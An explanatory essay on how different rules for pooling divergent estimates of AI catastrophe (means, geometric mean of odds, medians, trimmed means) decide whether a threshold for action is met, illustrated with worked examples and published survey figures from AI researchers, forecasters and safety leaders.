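# How combining divergent estimates of AI catastrophe decides whether a threshold for action is met

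## What is a threshold for action, and why does it need a pooled estimate?

A threshold for action is the probability of a harm at or above which a person, company or government takes a given measure against it. Weather services issue warnings on this principle, and aviation and nuclear regulators write related limits into their safety rules. In the debate over AI, the harm is a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. The measure might be anything from a grant for safety research to a halt in the training of more capable models. Informed people's estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe range from under 0.1% to over 50%, so they have to be combined into a single estimate before it can be compared with a threshold. A procedure for combining them is called a pooling rule, and two pooling rules applied to the same estimates can give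 results on opposite sides of the threshold.

Even with only two estimates, the method of averaging can decide whether a threshold is met. Suppose a government will pay for a safety measure if the probability of catastrophe is at least 2%, and it consults two advisers whom it trusts equally. One adviser answers 10% and the other 0.1%. The arithmetic mean (add the two and divide by two) is 5.05%, so the government pays. The geometric mean of odds, a common alternative that averages on a different scale, is about 1%, so the government doesn't pay, even though the advisers' estimates are the same.

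### Estimates, odds and log-odds

An estimate is one person's or one model's stated probability that a defined catastrophe happens by a stated date. Averaging estimates makes sense only if they share a definition and a date. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% a year from 2026 to 2100 agrees with someone who says "7% by 2100", because a yearly risk of 0.1% gives a total of about 7% over that period. Estimates can also differ because some are conditional on another event. Growiec and Prettner (2026) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that "p(doom)", the popular name for these estimates, typically means the probability of human extinction within this century. They separate it from the probability of extinction if transformative AI (AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people) arrives. An adviser who says 10% on that condition, and who gives transformative AI a 50% chance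 of arriving this century, has an unconditional estimate of 5%, leaving aside other routes to extinction.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds = p / (1 − p), and going back, p = odds / (1 + odds).

So 10% is odds of 1 to 9. For small probabilities the odds and the probability are almost the same number, and the difference only becomes large towards 50% and beyond. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Any base will do, and base 10 is the easiest to read:

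| Probability | Odds | Odds as a decimal | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.0010 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.0101 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.1111 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The step from 0.1% to 1% is much smaller than the step from 1% to 10% on the probability scale, but about the same size on the log-odds scale. The log-odds scale is a natural one for evidence. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new information, a piece of evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't multiplies the odds by ten, wherever they started. That evidence takes one person from 0.1% to about 1% and another from 10% to about 53%, and each moves by exactly 1 in base-10 log-odds.

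The geometric mean of odds pools estimates by averaging their log-odds and converting the result back. The two advisers' log-odds are −0.95 and −3.00, which average about −1.98. This corresponds to odds of roughly 1 to 95, or a probability of 1.04%. There is a long argument over whether averaging log-odds is better than averaging the probabilities themselves.

### Where a threshold comes from

The simplest way to get a threshold is to compare expected costs. Say a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk, so that a probability of p falls to (1 − r)p. Without the measure the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected total is C + (1 − r)pL. The measure is worth taking when the total with it is no larger than the loss without it, which simplifies to C ≤ prL, or

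p ≥ C / (rL).

With r = 0.1, and C = 1 and L = 1,000 in the same unit, the threshold is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 1%. At exactly 1%, the measure saves 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1, equal to C. If the measure removes a twentieth of the risk instead of a tenth, the threshold is 2%, as in the case of the two advisers.

Weather forecasters have long used the special case r = 1, where the protection is complete and the threshold is C/L, the cost-loss ratio. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith work out the average cost to people who are warned whenever the forecast probability passes some level, taking into account the share who heed the warning. The warning level that minimises this cost is C/L if that share stays fixed, but higher if frequent false alarms make people stop listening. Thresholds also differ between users, even for the same event. CAWCR, the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate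 Research, has each user choose a threshold based on their own costs and losses and on how the forecasts have performed. AI catastrophe likewise has no single threshold. A research grant and a halt to training have very different values of C and r, so the same pooled estimate could justify the grant but not the halt.

The threshold can also be written as odds, which will be useful below. The government wastes C if it acts when no catastrophe was coming, and forgoes rL − C in expectation if it fails to act when one was. The odds are the ratio of these two losses, C to rL − C. For the 2% threshold this is 1 to 49, so the government is treating a missed chance as 49 times worse than a wasted payment.

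Calculating the threshold requires estimates of C, r and L. For AI catastrophe, r is arguably the least certain, because no such catastrophe has happened and so nobody has observed how much a safety measure reduces the frequency. Changing r from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the threshold from 1% to 10%, which matters as much as most disputes about pooling. L is also hard to estimate when the loss is human extinction. Growiec and Prettner ask how much a benevolent planner, acting for humanity as a whole, would pay to reduce the risk of extinction. They find that the planner would pay a great deal even when the risk is low, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk could not be eliminated. That preference depends on their assumptions about welfare. If growth can improve life without limit, the expected gains can outweigh the expected loss, although the planner still pays heavily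 for safety. In the formula's terms, they are arguing that L is large enough to make the threshold very low for many measures, while the growth that humanity would give up by holding back belongs in C.

### Thresholds that nobody derived from costs

Many thresholds in use are set by how much risk a regulator or a society will tolerate, rather than by this formula. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

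Between the two British limits, costs matter again. The operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This resembles the expected-cost comparison, but weighted toward safety. If "grossly disproportionate" meant ten times (a figure chosen only for illustration), a measure with a threshold of 1% under the formula would become compulsory at 0.1%. The two advisers' estimates differ by a factor of 100, as do the two British limits, so their disagreement is large enough to move a risk from one limit to the other.

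AI companies mostly do not work with probabilities of harm. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen of them committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define those thresholds by a model's capabilities as well as by estimates of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that capability thresholds remain the usual practice, with capability used as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues mostly endorse this for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They want companies to set limits on risk first, then model how particular capabilities could lead to harm, and place each capability threshold where the estimated risk would pass the limit. Experts will disagree about that estimated risk too, so a company following this advice still has to pool their estimates, but earlier in the process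 and probably out of public view.

### Why a yes-or-no rule makes pooling matter

For many decisions the pooling rule makes little difference. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024), a survey of the philosophical literature, begins with three epidemiologists who put the chance that polio will be eradicated by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The arithmetic mean is 50% and the geometric mean of odds gives 48.9%. Hardly anyone would act differently on those two numbers. The rules diverge when some estimates are close to zero (or to 100%), as many estimates of AI catastrophe are. For the advisers who say 10% and 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is nearly five times the figure from the geometric mean of odds.

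Even then, a gap between pooled figures changes a yes-or-no decision only if the threshold falls inside the gap. Both advisers' estimates are above a threshold of 0.05% and below one of 20%, so any rule that gives a result between the lowest and highest estimates must agree with them in those cases. (Not every rule should stay within that range. Elkin and Pettigrew relay the case of a doctor who is 97% confident of a patient's drug dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of it. It seems reasonable for the doctor to become more than 97% confident.) For thresholds between 0.1% and 10%, the advisers disagree about whether to act, so the decision depends on how their estimates are pooled. If the threshold is above 1.04% and no higher than 5.05%, one of the two averages meets it and the other does not.

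When the pooled estimate is close to the threshold, a very small change in one adviser's estimate can change the decision. If the threshold in the worked example were 1% instead of 2%, the measure would pass, because the geometric mean of odds is 1.04%. But if the more optimistic adviser then revised 0.1% down to 0.09%, a change of one hundredth of a percentage point, the pooled figure would drop to 0.99% and the measure would fail. The arithmetic mean would barely move, from 5.05% to 5.045%.

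The cutoff would be less abrupt if the government asked how much to spend instead of whether to spend, because a slightly lower estimate would then mean a slightly lower budget. The pooling rule would still matter, though. Under the 2% threshold, the measure costs 1, and its expected benefit is about 2.5 using the arithmetic mean and about 0.5 using the geometric mean of odds, which is a large difference for a budget too. Koessler and colleagues also recommend a less rigid approach, in which risk thresholds inform a decision alongside other considerations instead of being the sole basis of a strict rule.

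One of their arguments for thresholds is that a company with a product to release has a strong incentive to decide, after seeing the risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable. A limit fixed in advance prevents this. They acknowledge that it also strengthens the incentive to produce a low estimate. Choosing the pooling rule freely is an easy way to produce one. Suppose a company has promised not to proceed if the risk is 2% or more, and holds estimates of 10% and 0.1%. It can proceed without breaking its promise by pooling them with the geometric mean of odds, which gives about 1%. A threshold announced without a pooling rule therefore leaves the company some freedom to decide whether the threshold is met. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a corporate board that is liable for an injury if its collective probability that the product would cause harm was above some threshold. They argue that the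 members of a group bear some responsibility for how the group forms its opinions, which would include their choice of pooling rule.

### The best forecast and the number to act on

Elkin and Pettigrew note that people pool estimates to summarise expert views for a policymaker, check a group's track record, revise their own opinions or decide on a group's behalf. They hold that no single pooling strategy suits every occasion. For thresholds, the most important distinction is between pooling to get the most accurate forecast and pooling to get a probability to act on.

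The Brier score is a standard way to score accuracy. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The score doesn't depend on C, r or L, but a decision can be very sensitive to which side of the threshold an error falls on. Suppose advisers give estimates of 10% and 0.1% for each of a hundred separate risks, and 3 of the 100 would lead to disaster without any measures. Forecasting 1.04% every time, the geometric mean of odds, gives an average Brier score of 0.02948, while forecasting 5.05%, the arithmetic mean, gives 0.02952. The geometric mean of odds is therefore slightly more accurate, but it leads to the worse decision. Taking the measure in all hundred cases would cost 100 and save an expected 3 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 150, yet a government that relied on the 1.04%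 forecast would never take it, because 1.04% is below the threshold.

In the example, the more accurate forecast leads to the worse decision only when the frequency of disaster lies in a fairly narrow range, between 2% and about 3%. Still, this shows that evidence about which rule forecasts best is not enough to determine which rule to act on.

Some people would reject this distinction. On the usual account of rational choice, a decision-maker has one probability for an event, the best available guess, and caution enters through the size of L or the level of the threshold. Someone who lowers the threshold because extinction is so bad, and then also raises the probability for that reason, has counted the same consideration twice. That objection seems right, but it leaves open which pooling rule produces the best guess. A single number also hides how much the estimates disagree. Two advisers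 who both say 5.05% have the same arithmetic mean as two who say 10% and 0.1%, but the second pair can't both be close to the truth, and finding out why they differ might change the pooled figure a lot. If the government can safely wait for that, the spread of the estimates is a reason to investigate before deciding. Otherwise, it has to choose a pooling rule and act on the result.

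## How can the same estimates pass under one rule and fail under another?

Suppose a government asks seven advisers, all of whom it trusts equally, for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. They answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3%, 10%, 25% and 60%. Six simple pooling rules turn these seven answers into anything from 0.01% to 60%, and the table shows which of the results would pass at four different thresholds:

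| Pooling rule | Pooled estimate | Threshold 1% | Threshold 2% | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 0.01% | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Median | 3% | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 7.7% | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Arithmetic mean | 14.1% | pass | pass | pass | pass |
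| Highest estimate | 60% | pass | pass | pass | pass |

At a threshold of 1%, the government should act under all four rules in the middle of the table. The geometric mean of odds fails once the threshold reaches 2%, the median fails at 5%, and the mean without the highest and lowest estimates fails at 10%.

### Computing each rule

The n estimates, in increasing order, are p₁ to pₙ. The lowest rule takes p₁ and the highest rule takes pₙ, and a decision theory supports each. When n is odd, the median is the middle estimate, number (n + 1)/2 in the order, which here is the fourth, 3%.

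The arithmetic mean is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The seven estimates add up to 98.51%, and a seventh of that is 14.1%.

A trimmed mean drops the m lowest and the m highest estimates and averages the rest:

(pₘ₊₁ + … + pₙ₋ₘ) / (n − 2m).

A trimmed mean drops the m highest and m lowest estimates and averages the rest. For a panel of seven, m = 0 gives the arithmetic mean and m = 3 leaves only the median. With m = 1, the five remaining estimates add up to 38.5% and average 7.7%. With m = 2, the average is 4.5%, so a government with a 5% threshold would act if it dropped one estimate from each end but not if it dropped two. Anyone who proposes a trimmed mean therefore has to fix m in advance too.

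The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Each estimate first becomes odds, and then log-odds:

| Estimate | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 0.4% | 1 to 249 | −2.40 |
| 3% | 1 to 32.3 | −1.51 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −0.48 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | +0.18 |

The last column adds up to −12.16, which averages −1.74. (In natural logarithms the average is −4.00.) Converting back gives odds of about 1 to 55, or a probability of 1.8%. Written without logarithms, with o₁ to oₙ for the odds, the rule is

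O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = O / (1 + O).

Multiplying the seven probabilities together and taking the seventh root, without converting them to odds, gives 1.5%. The same operation on the seven probabilities of no catastrophe (99.99%, 99.9% and so on) gives 82.5%, so the two results add up to only 84%. Dividing each by their sum brings the total to 100% and turns the 1.5% into 1.8%, the same result as the geometric mean of odds.

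If the government trusted some advisers more than others, it could give each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It would multiply each adviser's probability by their weight and add the results, or do the same with the log-odds and convert the total back to a probability.

### Why the two means are so far apart

One adviser's estimate contributes 60 of the 98.51 percentage points summed to calculate the arithmetic mean. The three highest estimates make up 96% of that sum, and the three lowest make up about 0.5%. If the three lowest had all been zero, the mean would have been 14.0% instead of 14.1%.

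The arithmetic mean of n estimates can't be lower than the highest estimate divided by n, because none of the others can be below zero. For this panel of seven, the minimum is 60% / 7, or about 8.6%, so one adviser's estimate of 60% is enough to meet the thresholds of 1%, 2% and 5%, whatever the other six think. With a 2% threshold, one estimate of 60% would be enough for a panel of up to thirty, even if everyone else said that a catastrophe was impossible.

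The geometric mean of odds has no such floor. An adviser who answers exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, which makes the pooled estimate zero however worried everyone else is. An answer of 100% makes the pooled estimate 100%, and with one answer of each kind the rule gives no result. In practice, someone has to exclude these answers or replace them with a very small or very large probability, and the pooled estimate under this rule is sensitive to which replacement they choose.

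When every estimate is below 50%, the geometric mean of odds never gives a higher probability than the arithmetic mean, because log-odds are a concave function of probability in that range. The second derivative of ln(p / (1 − p)) is 1/(1 − p)² − 1/p², which is negative when p is less than one half. For the earlier pair of advisers, at 0.1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05%. In base-10 log-odds, this is only 0.32 below the higher estimate but 1.73 above the lower one, so averaging the log-odds gives a much lower result.

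When differing estimates are all above 50%, the geometric mean of odds is higher than the arithmetic mean. For estimates of 90% and 99.9%, the geometric mean of odds is 99% and the arithmetic mean is 95%. The geometric mean of odds gives extra influence to estimates near 0% or 100%, so it doesn't always favor optimists, but on AI catastrophe nearly all the estimates that extreme are near 0%. The seven-adviser panel has one member above 50%, so its geometric mean of odds isn't guaranteed to be lower than its arithmetic mean, although it is. A panel of 1%, 1% and 99.9999% also has one member above 50%, but its geometric mean of odds is 82% and its arithmetic mean is 34%.

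### What happens when one adviser changes or leaves

Suppose that the least worried adviser thinks again and answers one in a million instead of 0.01%. Or suppose that the most worried one goes from 60% to 99%. Or one of them might resign from the panel. The pooled estimates would then be:

| Rule | As given | Lowest cut to one in a million | Highest raised to 99% | Lowest adviser leaves | Highest adviser leaves |
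|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 0.94% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 0.87% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| Mean without highest and lowest | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| Arithmetic mean | 14.1% | 14.1% | 19.6% | 16.4% | 6.4% |

The first change, less than a hundredth of a percentage point, is too small to show in the arithmetic mean. But it lowers the geometric mean of odds from 1.8% to 0.94%, so a measure with a 1% threshold now fails. On a panel of seven, each tenfold cut in one adviser's odds divides the pooled odds by the seventh root of ten, about 1.39. To bring the pooled estimate below 1%, the least worried adviser would have to go from one in 10,000 to about one in 640,000. It is hard to imagine what evidence about AI could separate those two numbers, and a person who means "almost certainly not" could easily write down either.

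The second change raises the arithmetic mean by 5.6 percentage points without moving it across any of the four thresholds. It raises the geometric mean of odds only from 1.8% to 3.2%, but that takes it past the 2% threshold.

Neither change affects the median, or the mean without the highest and lowest estimates. Trimming therefore protects against careless answers, but the two estimates it drops don't affect the result equally. Removing only the 0.01% would raise the arithmetic mean from 14.1% to 16.4%, while removing only the 60% would lower it to 6.4%. When most of a panel is well below 50%, a trimmed mean in effect discounts the most worried member. The effect is reversed on the log-odds scale, where the 0.01% is the more distant outlier. Dropping the same two advisers and taking the geometric mean of the other five's odds gives 2.1%, slightly higher than before, so a measure that had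 failed at a 2% threshold would pass.

The last two columns of the table show that the median more than doubles when the adviser with the lowest estimate leaves and nearly halves when the one with the highest leaves. In a small panel with widely spaced estimates, the median is protected from changes in the outer estimates but depends heavily on who is on the panel.

### The median as a majority vote

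With an odd number of advisers, comparing the median estimate with the threshold gives the same result as a majority vote in which each adviser votes yes if their estimate is at or above the threshold. At a 2% threshold, four of the seven advisers would vote yes (those with estimates of 3%, 10%, 25% and 60%), so the measure passes. At 5%, only three would, so it fails.

The same reasoning applies to any other position in the order. With n advisers, the k-th lowest estimate meets a threshold exactly when at least n − k + 1 of their estimates do. On this panel of seven, a government that used the third-lowest estimate, 0.4%, would need five votes to act, and one that used the second-highest, 25%, would need two. Using the lowest estimate requires unanimity, and using the highest requires only one vote. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*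 (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) treats all of these rules as one family, the order functions, with the median in the middle.

The median can disagree with a majority vote when the panel has an even number of advisers. If the 60% adviser leaves, the usual median is halfway between 0.4% and 3%, or 1.7%. Three of the remaining six advisers are above 1%, and the same three are above 2%, so the vote is tied at both thresholds. But under the median, the measure passes at 1% and fails at 2%. The result also depends on the scale, which doesn't happen with an odd panel, because halfway between the same two estimates in log-odds is 1.1%. Laraki and Varloot keep the two middle values separate. A tie then defeats the measure if the lower value is used and carries it if the upper value is used.

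The statistician Francis Galton (1907) made the voting argument for the median in *Ballot Box*, a letter to *Nature* about a competition in which some 800 people guessed the dressed weight of an ox. He held that a vote must settle on the median, because a majority would reject any other number as too high or too low. On the seven-adviser panel, five members think the arithmetic mean of 14.1% is too high, and four think 1.8% is too low. Galton proposed that juries use the median to set damages, and that councils use it to set grants of money.

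Galton's argument is about fair voting, and he said he didn't mean to enter the technical dispute over whether the median or some kind of mean was better. A council can reasonably set a grant at whatever amount most of its members will accept, but the probability of a catastrophe is supposed to reflect evidence, and five advisers who find 14.1% too high may be wrong.

### Careless and strategic answers

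Galton also complained, according to his biographer Karl Pearson in *Statistical Investigations*, that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". With the median, a crank who answers 99% counts for as much as a moderate who answers 4%. Galton pointed out that removing any one entry from a list moves the median by only half a place, while it may change the mean of a short list a great deal. Half a place is very little among 800 guesses, but among seven it is the difference between 3% and 6.5%.

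How much the argument about cranks should count depends on who gives the extreme answers. Galton took the wild guesses at both ends of the range in the ox competition as one sign that many entrants weren't experts, though a correspondent insisted that most were butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle. On AI catastrophe, informed people hold estimates near both ends of the range, so an extreme answer isn't by itself a sign of carelessness.

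People may also exaggerate on purpose. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) study how a community can combine its members' proposals for dividing a budget. They reject the mean at the outset because it is easy to manipulate. A voter who wants a 60–40 split can ask for 100–0 to pull the average closer to 60–40.

The advisers could do the same. If the threshold is 20%, the adviser who honestly believes 25% wants the government to act, but the arithmetic mean is only 14.1%. This adviser can push the mean just over 20% by answering 67%. The less worried advisers can do almost nothing in response, because even if the lowest three all answered zero, the mean would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With the geometric mean of odds, both sides can change the result by exaggerating. At a 2% threshold, the 25% adviser can get the measure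 passed by answering 42%, and at a 1% threshold, the least worried adviser can block it by answering one in a million.

An adviser can't pull the median closer to their own estimate by exaggerating. If the median is 3%, someone who believes 0.1% gains nothing by answering zero, because the median stays at 3%. They could move it only by answering above 3%, which would raise it. Laraki and Varloot look for rules with this property for decisions that depend on a threshold, such as volcanic alerts. An organiser can sometimes get honest answers by paying forecasters for accuracy, but they point out that this doesn't work when the event is far in the future or a bad decision could be catastrophic.

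The median's protection works only if an adviser wants the pooled number to be close to their sincere estimate. An adviser who works for an AI company and wants every measure to fail will still answer zero, whatever they believe. If the 60% adviser did this, the middle estimate would drop from 3% to 0.4%. One dishonest adviser can move the median by one place at most, which may be enough to change the decision on a panel of seven but rarely would be on a panel of a hundred.

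Other rules besides the ordinary median also give nobody a reason to exaggerate. Both papers build on a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin about rules that have this property, treat all members alike, and return the shared answer when everyone agrees. Every such rule for n people pools their n answers with n − 1 fixed numbers, or "phantoms", chosen in advance, and takes the median. For seven advisers there are six phantoms. Three at 0% and three at 100% cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Six at 100% give the highest estimate, and six at 0% give the lowest.

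Freeman and colleagues focus on phantoms spread evenly between the two ends, at 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 6/7. When a budget is divided between two options, this spacing gives the only continuous rule of Moulin's kind that also respects proportions. If three of seven advisers answered 100% and the other four answered 0%, the result would be 3/7, the same as the arithmetic mean. Freeman and colleagues note that their results could also apply to pooling probabilities. On the seven estimates, the rule gives 25% because that is the largest figure y for which at least a share y of the panel answers y or more; two of the seven advisers (29%) answer 25% or higher. So a government that worries about exaggeration could choose a rule that gives 3% or one that gives 25%, and both are equally safe from it in Moulin's sense.

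### What the median leaves out

With a threshold of 5%, the measure fails under the median rule because four of the seven advisers put the risk below 5%. It would still fail if the three worried advisers all raised their estimates to 99%, although the arithmetic mean would then be 43%. If those three had instead answered 3.1%, 3.2% and 3.3%, the arithmetic mean would be 1.9%. The median would stay at 3% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a panel on which three of the seven members are nearly certain of disaster from one on which nobody puts the risk above 3.3%.

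Freeman and colleagues give a starker example from budgeting. If a hundred people want to spend everything on one project and ninety-nine want to spend everything on another, the median gives the whole budget to the first. Similarly, if a hundred panelists put the risk of catastrophe at 0% and ninety-nine put it at 100%, the median is 0%. Laraki and Varloot call this lack of diversity the main drawback of the order functions. When estimates of a single risk differ, each of these rules returns one adviser's estimate rather than a blend of several.

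Someone who regards the panel as a small parliament may not mind that the median ignores how extreme an estimate is, since elections also count a mild preference the same as a strong one. This is harder to accept when the threshold comes from costs and losses, because that calculation depends on the size of the probability, and whether three advisers say 10% or 99% seems relevant to it. The best defense of the median is that the exact size of an extreme answer is mostly noise. People who say 60% and people who say 90% may have the same vague sense that things look bad, in which case the median discards little information. But this defense only supports discounting the difference between 60% and 90%, and the median also discards the difference between 3.1% and 60%.

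### Medians that do not add up

A second fault appears when a panel estimates several causes of catastrophe separately. Take three advisers and three causes, and assume that at most one of the causes can produce the catastrophe, so that each adviser's total is the sum of the three:

| | Loss of control of AI | AI-designed pandemic | AI-driven war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% |
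| Second adviser | 0.5% | 9% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Third adviser | 0.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 10% |
| Median | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% |

All three advisers put the total risk at 10%. But the median for each cause is 0.5%, and the three medians add up to 1.5%. If the threshold is 5%, the measure passes when the government asks about the total and fails when it asks about each cause and adds up the medians. An organisation that wanted a low number could get one by dividing the risk into enough causes, as long as its advisers worried about different ones.

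The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem. It gives 3.33% for each cause, which adds up to the 10% it gives for the total. The geometric mean of odds has the problem in a milder form. It gives 1.34% for each cause, which adds up to 4.0%, but 10% for the total. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) states more generally that, for two events that can't both happen, averaging probabilities gives the same answer whether one pools before or after adding, but logarithmic pooling, the family that includes the geometric mean of odds, does not.

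Laraki and Varloot cite an older theorem: if a rule uses the same formula for every event, and computes each event's pooled probability only from the advisers' probabilities for that event, it must be a weighted average. They add that advisers can gain by misreporting their estimates under a weighted average unless one adviser has all the weight. A government that wants the pooled probabilities of separate causes to add up automatically must therefore accept a rule that rewards exaggeration or let one adviser's estimates decide.

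Some methods partly fix this. When the outcomes have a natural order, such as the number of deaths, Laraki and Varloot take, for each level of harm, the median of the advisers' probabilities that the harm is no worse than that level. These medians always form one consistent distribution. For outcomes with no natural order, Freeman and colleagues start with all the phantoms at zero and raise them until the pooled shares add up to 100%. That makes the parts consistent, but the pooled figure for one cause then depends on what the advisers said about the other causes.

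Something similar to the three-adviser example may have happened in a real panel. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks for experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on shorter-range questions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, reports the superforecasters' median probabilities of human extinction by 2100: 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from pathogens and 0.0043% from causes that humans have no part in. These add up to 0.47%, about half the superforecasters' median of 1% for extinction from all causes.

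The arithmetic of medians may not explain all of that gap. The Institute asked about the total separately, so people may have given totals that didn't match their own estimates for each cause. The figures for pathogens come from a later survey that not everyone answered, and the total also covers causes that weren't on the list. Still, a government with a 0.5% threshold for extinction risk would have acted if it had used the superforecasters' direct answer, but not if it had added up their medians for each cause.

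## How far apart are published estimates, and what do the rules make of them?

Large surveys of real people show a gap between the median and the arithmetic mean similar to the one among the seven imaginary advisers. The largest is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, the research group that runs it, lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 in its *FAQ*. In one question, AI researchers estimate the probability that future advances in AI cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The general version of the question sets no date.

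In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered that version of the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their arithmetic mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. With a threshold of 10%, a government would have acted if it used the mean but not if it used the median. The geometric mean of odds can't be calculated from these answers without adjusting them, because some researchers said 0% and others said 100%.

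The next round took place in December 2024, but its results did not come out until September 2026. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023, and 1,580 respondents qualified for the analysis. Between the two rounds, the median doubled while the mean rose by about two percentage points. The median met a 10% threshold only in the later round, while the mean met it in both.

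People tend to answer questions like this in round numbers, so the median of a large survey can double, jumping from one round number to the next, when only a few people change their minds. The 2024 round used three wordings of the question, and 51% of the 1,489 answers to them were 10% or higher. If twenty or so of those people had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%, while the mean would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

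*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents to a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Wording alone therefore decides whether a rule that requires a median estimate of at least 10% is met, since only the higher figure is a majority of respondents.

The mean depends heavily on the highest estimates. In the 2024 round, 26% of the researchers gave an answer of 25% or higher. Even if everyone else had said zero, the mean would still be at least 6.5%, so those researchers alone would be enough to meet a 5% threshold.

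### Safety leaders and forecasting panels

People who work on catastrophic risk professionally give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine of them answered 70% or more, which accounts for at least 10.7 percentage points of the mean. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and any other cause. The 25% is therefore not the group's estimate for AI alone, though AI probably accounts for much of it.

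Forecasting panels have produced much lower figures. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and about 3% among domain experts. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the public release of ChatGPT. The medians also don't show the long upper tail. Among experts and superforecasters together, one participant in twenty put the risk at about 37% or more, which is enough on its own to keep the combined group's mean at or above roughly 1.8%.

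The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates from a newer panel, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panelists estimated the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert estimate is 2%. In the rapid scenario, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the median is 10%.

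Each figure is conditional on a scenario. To get an overall estimate, a government has to weight each figure by the probability of its scenario. The rule for this step is undisputed, because the laws of probability require a weighted arithmetic mean. Suppose these two scenarios were the only possibilities and one person held both median views. If this person gave the rapid scenario a 25% chance, the overall risk would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The risk would reach 5% if that chance rose to 37.5%, so whether it met a 5% threshold would depend on how likely the person thought rapid AI progress was.

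The table compares these groups' estimates with the four thresholds used for the seven advisers. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures are medians, so its groups have no entry for the mean.

| Group | Event and horizon | Median | Mean | Thresholds met by the median | Thresholds met by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% | 16.2% | 1%, 2%, 5% | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% |
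| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no date | 10% | 18.3% | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | | none | |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | about 3% | | 1%, 2% | |
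| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2% | | 1%, 2% | |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 10% | | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% | |

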